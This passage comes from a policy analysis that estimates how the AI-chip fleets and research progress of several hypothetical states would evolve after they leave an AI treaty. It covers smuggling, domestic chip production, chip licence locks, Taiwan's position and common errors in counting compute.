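Within each column, the estimates for the four states differ by at most five months, but they change completely between the low column and the high one. The strength of the feedback from AI researchers therefore affects when a state stalls much more than the state's chip supply does.

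In the middle case, the United States stalls first even though it has by far the most chips, because its fleet is the only one that shrinks noticeably. The European importer lasts longer because 5,000 smuggled chips add 7 percent to its small fleet in the first year. The importer is still much less dangerous, since the United States has more than 400 times as many chips after a year.

The dates for the small states are probably too late. The 3.5-fold rate comes from an industry with millions of chips for experiments, and a state with 70,000 chips could test far fewer ideas. It could copy published methods at first, but a treaty that banned research would leave few new ones to copy. If efficiency at first grew at half that rate (about 1.9-fold a year), the first doubling would take about 15 months with a fixed fleet and feedback of 0.6. By this definition, such a state would be stalled from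 the first day, though it could still make the jump to its fleet's limit.

That jump matters most if the dangerous capability lies close to the treaty's cap. In the middle case, all four states could reach a threshold of 100 times the cap with their first runs. If the threshold were 1,000 times the cap, the United States could reach it using only its largest site. China would have to link several sites or spend about 11 months improving its methods. The Gulf state would need about 14 months of research before its final run, or 27 months at half speed. The European importer would need about two and a half years, or five years at half speed.

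### The input that most changes each answer

An analyst can find which input matters most by moving each one in turn from its low to its high value while keeping the others at their middle values. The table shows which input changes the fleet most, and by how much.

| State | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Starting stock (26 million) | Starting stock (23 million) |
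| China | Starting stock (2.4 million) | Home production (9.4 million) |
| Gulf state | Success of the seizure (220,000) | Success of the seizure (190,000) |
| European importer | Success of the seizure (52,000) | Smuggling (94,000) |

For the United States, home production is a close second in importance by the fifth year, with a change of 19 million. China's home production becomes about as important as its starting stock in the second year and nearly twice as important by the third. Wear is never the most important factor for any state, even with a range from 1 to 9 percent.

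In the European case, 20,000 smuggled chips a year would be a tiny fraction of the world stock of 44 million, but they would double the importer's fleet within five years. Coalition inspectors who focus only on large shipments could miss smuggling on this scale.

The coalition can affect some of these inputs before a state leaves. The CSIS report describes a January 2025 US rule that would have limited countries such as the Emirates and India to 49,901 H100e each through 2027. The Trump administration dropped it that May. A similar limit would have held the Gulf state's own stock to about 50,000, but the rule also let approved American companies put up to 7 percent of their AI compute in any one of these countries. Google had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, so it could have placed 350,000 in a single Gulf state, more than the whole stock assumed here. A limit meant to prevent breakouts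 would have to count foreign-owned chips too.

### A large stock against a small chip industry

In the first years, a state with many chips and no factories would usually do better than one with a few chips and a small industry, because new production adds to a fleet slowly. In the middle case for China, chips it makes after the cutoff are only 12 percent of its fleet after one year and 28 percent after five. Over those five years it makes 1.2 million H100e, less than half of what it starts with.

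The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) made a similar comparison when it argued against selling Nvidia's H200 to China. It calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Buying that many shortly before leaving a treaty would double China's starting fleet of 3 million H100e. In the middle case, the purchase would provide two and a half times as much computing power as five years of domestic production. In the high case, total domestic production would match the purchase during the third year.

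Production matters more the longer the contest lasts. In the high case for China, its fleet reaches 16.5 million in the fifth year, more than the United States would have in its low case. Even the high case excludes Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, which a cutoff of chipmaking machines should prevent.

The post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan would cut everyone off from Taiwanese chips, while outsiders could hardly stop Chinese chip production without bombing the factories. That seems right over one or two years, but over five years the post probably underestimates China's need for foreign photoresist, lasers and spare parts.

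A large stock of imported chips is much less useful if suppliers can lock them. Suppose all 175,000 of the Gulf state's chips need a new licence every 30 days. If the state gets them all working immediately, its 105,000 training chips could do about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP before they stop, which is still about 110 times the ceiling. If taking over the site uses up three weeks, they could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The state would then have almost no computing power left, whereas a European importer with 40,000 unlocked chips could keep training for years.

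Taiwan is a different kind of exception, because its chip industry would help it most in the first weeks. At Nvidia's expected output for 2026, about 440,000 H100e ship every week, and packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment. Up to 3.5 million H100e could therefore be between packaging and delivery at any time, many of them in Taiwan. If Taiwan seized a quarter of them, it would have almost 900,000, more than Huawei made in 2026. A shortage of HBM would then cut its production sharply. Running the seized chips would also take well over a gigawatt of data centres, far more than Taiwan has.

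China could run short of memory too. If CXMT's new HBM line failed, China could still make chips with slower memory, but the equation would count them in full and so overstate how much they help.

### Why the AI Futures Project thinks compute favours the United States

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found the same American and Chinese shares among known large clusters. The AI Futures Project expected these shares to hold through 2027 and thought China would not make large numbers of its own chips until the early 2030s. That could be delayed to the late 2030s if the United States enforced its export controls strictly and extended them to key equipment and components.

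Although the United States has five times as much compute as China, China stays only three to six months behind in the group's scenario, because the lead also depends on how many chips one project controls. China puts chips equal to 10 percent of the world's compute into a single national effort. American chips stay divided among rival companies, and the leading one has 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute, or one and a half to two times as much as the Chinese project.

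The same point applies to the American estimate above, which assumes the government can take over most of the country's chips. If OpenAI were the only company to join the sprint, with the 1.74 million H100e it was using in December 2025, the United States would have fewer training chips than the 1.8 million China assigns to training in its middle case.

Critics replied that China might make up the difference with talent, since it has four times the population and twice as many science and engineering PhD graduates. The AI Futures Project answers that good methods spread quickly between countries and that researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model, having 1,000 times as many researchers, all as good as the best, speeds up progress only 25-fold. It also notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

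This is good evidence that a few thousand extra researchers couldn't make up for a state's shortage of chips. It is weaker evidence that a fixed fleet must stall, because a 25-fold speed-up would be enormous. If AI systems provided that much extra talent soon after a state left the treaty, the middle estimates would put the stall much too early.

The argument also assumes that Taiwan keeps selling to the United States. The AI Futures Project places TSMC within the American sphere of influence because TSMC needs equipment from the United States and its allies. In the American case above, those allies and Taiwan have joined the other side. The United States would then rely on its existing stock of chips and could lose its lead in new chips for years, though a lead of 29 million H100e over China would take a long time to disappear.

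### Europe 2031 and chips as protection

The Europe 2031 scenario treats domestic computing power as a deterrent. It argues that if a continent owns a meaningful share of the world's AI compute, foreign companies and governments "will think twice" before restricting its access to AI models or infrastructure. It puts Europe's share at roughly 5 percent, rising to 8 percent in 2028 and falling back to just above 5 percent in 2031. In a more ambitious version, Europe reaches 15 percent by 2031, with most of the gain coming from the American share.

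National ownership of chips makes sense as protection against an ordinary trade dispute. A country with its own chips could run open-weight models if an American company closed its accounts, so threatening to close them would be less useful. In the European estimate, the state keeps every chip it owns after the cutoff and, on average, half of the foreign-owned ones. Moving 30,000 chips from foreign to national ownership would raise the low case from 40,000 chips to 70,000.

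Deterrence would work less well against a treaty coalition, because the coalition imposes the cutoff to stop the state from training. The more chips the state owns, the more reason the coalition has to act quickly. Domestic compute would let the state train for longer, but it wouldn't make the coalition hesitate unless the state could also retaliate. The Netherlands could retaliate by withholding lithography machines and Germany by withholding Zeiss optics, but a European state without such an industry would have only its chips.

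A state may also host a data centre that it does not own. One of Europe's largest planned sites is at Sines in Portugal, and Epoch AI names the British company Nscale as its owner and Microsoft as its user. If Portugal left a treaty, it would have to seize the site, just as the Gulf state would have to seize those it hosts.

### Common errors

The most damaging error is to count unbuilt data centres. Voronoi (2025) lists the United Arab Emirates with more than 23 million H100e, second only to the United States, but with only about 188,000 chips. Each chip would need the computing power of 122 H100s, which is impossible. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world total for January 2026 that is smaller than Voronoi's figure for the Emirates alone. Voronoi probably included planned sites.

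Plans can differ greatly from what exists on the day of a cutoff:

| Site | Installed in 2026 (H100e) | Planned (H100e) | Overstatement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stargate UAE | 250,000 (projected for December) | 2 million in January 2028 | 8 times |
| Sines, Portugal | 32,000 | 470,000 in September 2027 | 15 times |

Even fast builders can fall behind. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy rank the United Arab Emirates as one of the two most competitive places to build, but calculate that a Middle East war that delayed projects by 18 months would drop it to fourth. Europe 2031 also warns that some of the sites in its forecast may never be built.

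Counting data centres is no better a way to estimate how many AI chips a state has. According to Taipei Times (2026), the United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country, but most data centres run websites and company software and have few AI chips or none.

Power capacity can also be a misleading measure of compute, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. Europe 2031 puts China's share of world AI compute at 11.5 percent in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100e, leaving out smuggled chips. Applying the gigawatt share to the world's 44 million H100e would give China about 5 million, while the H100e share gives about 2.2 million.

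Counting every interruption as a dead chip makes a cutoff look more effective than it is. If the central failure rate were the 9 percent a year derived from Meta's interruptions, 20 million of the original 32 million American chips would still work after five years, compared with 27.5 million at 3 percent. After one year the difference is only 6 percent of the fleet, so the error matters little for a short sprint.

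Progress can also continue after chip deliveries stop. The Gulf state's chip fleet hardly changes in its middle case, but if its research started at the full rate, its methods would become about 2.8 times as efficient in the first year and nearly ten times as efficient in three. At half that starting rate, they would become about 1.7 times as efficient in the first year. A coalition that relaxed after stopping the last shipment would overlook these gains and the much larger jump from the first unrestricted training run.
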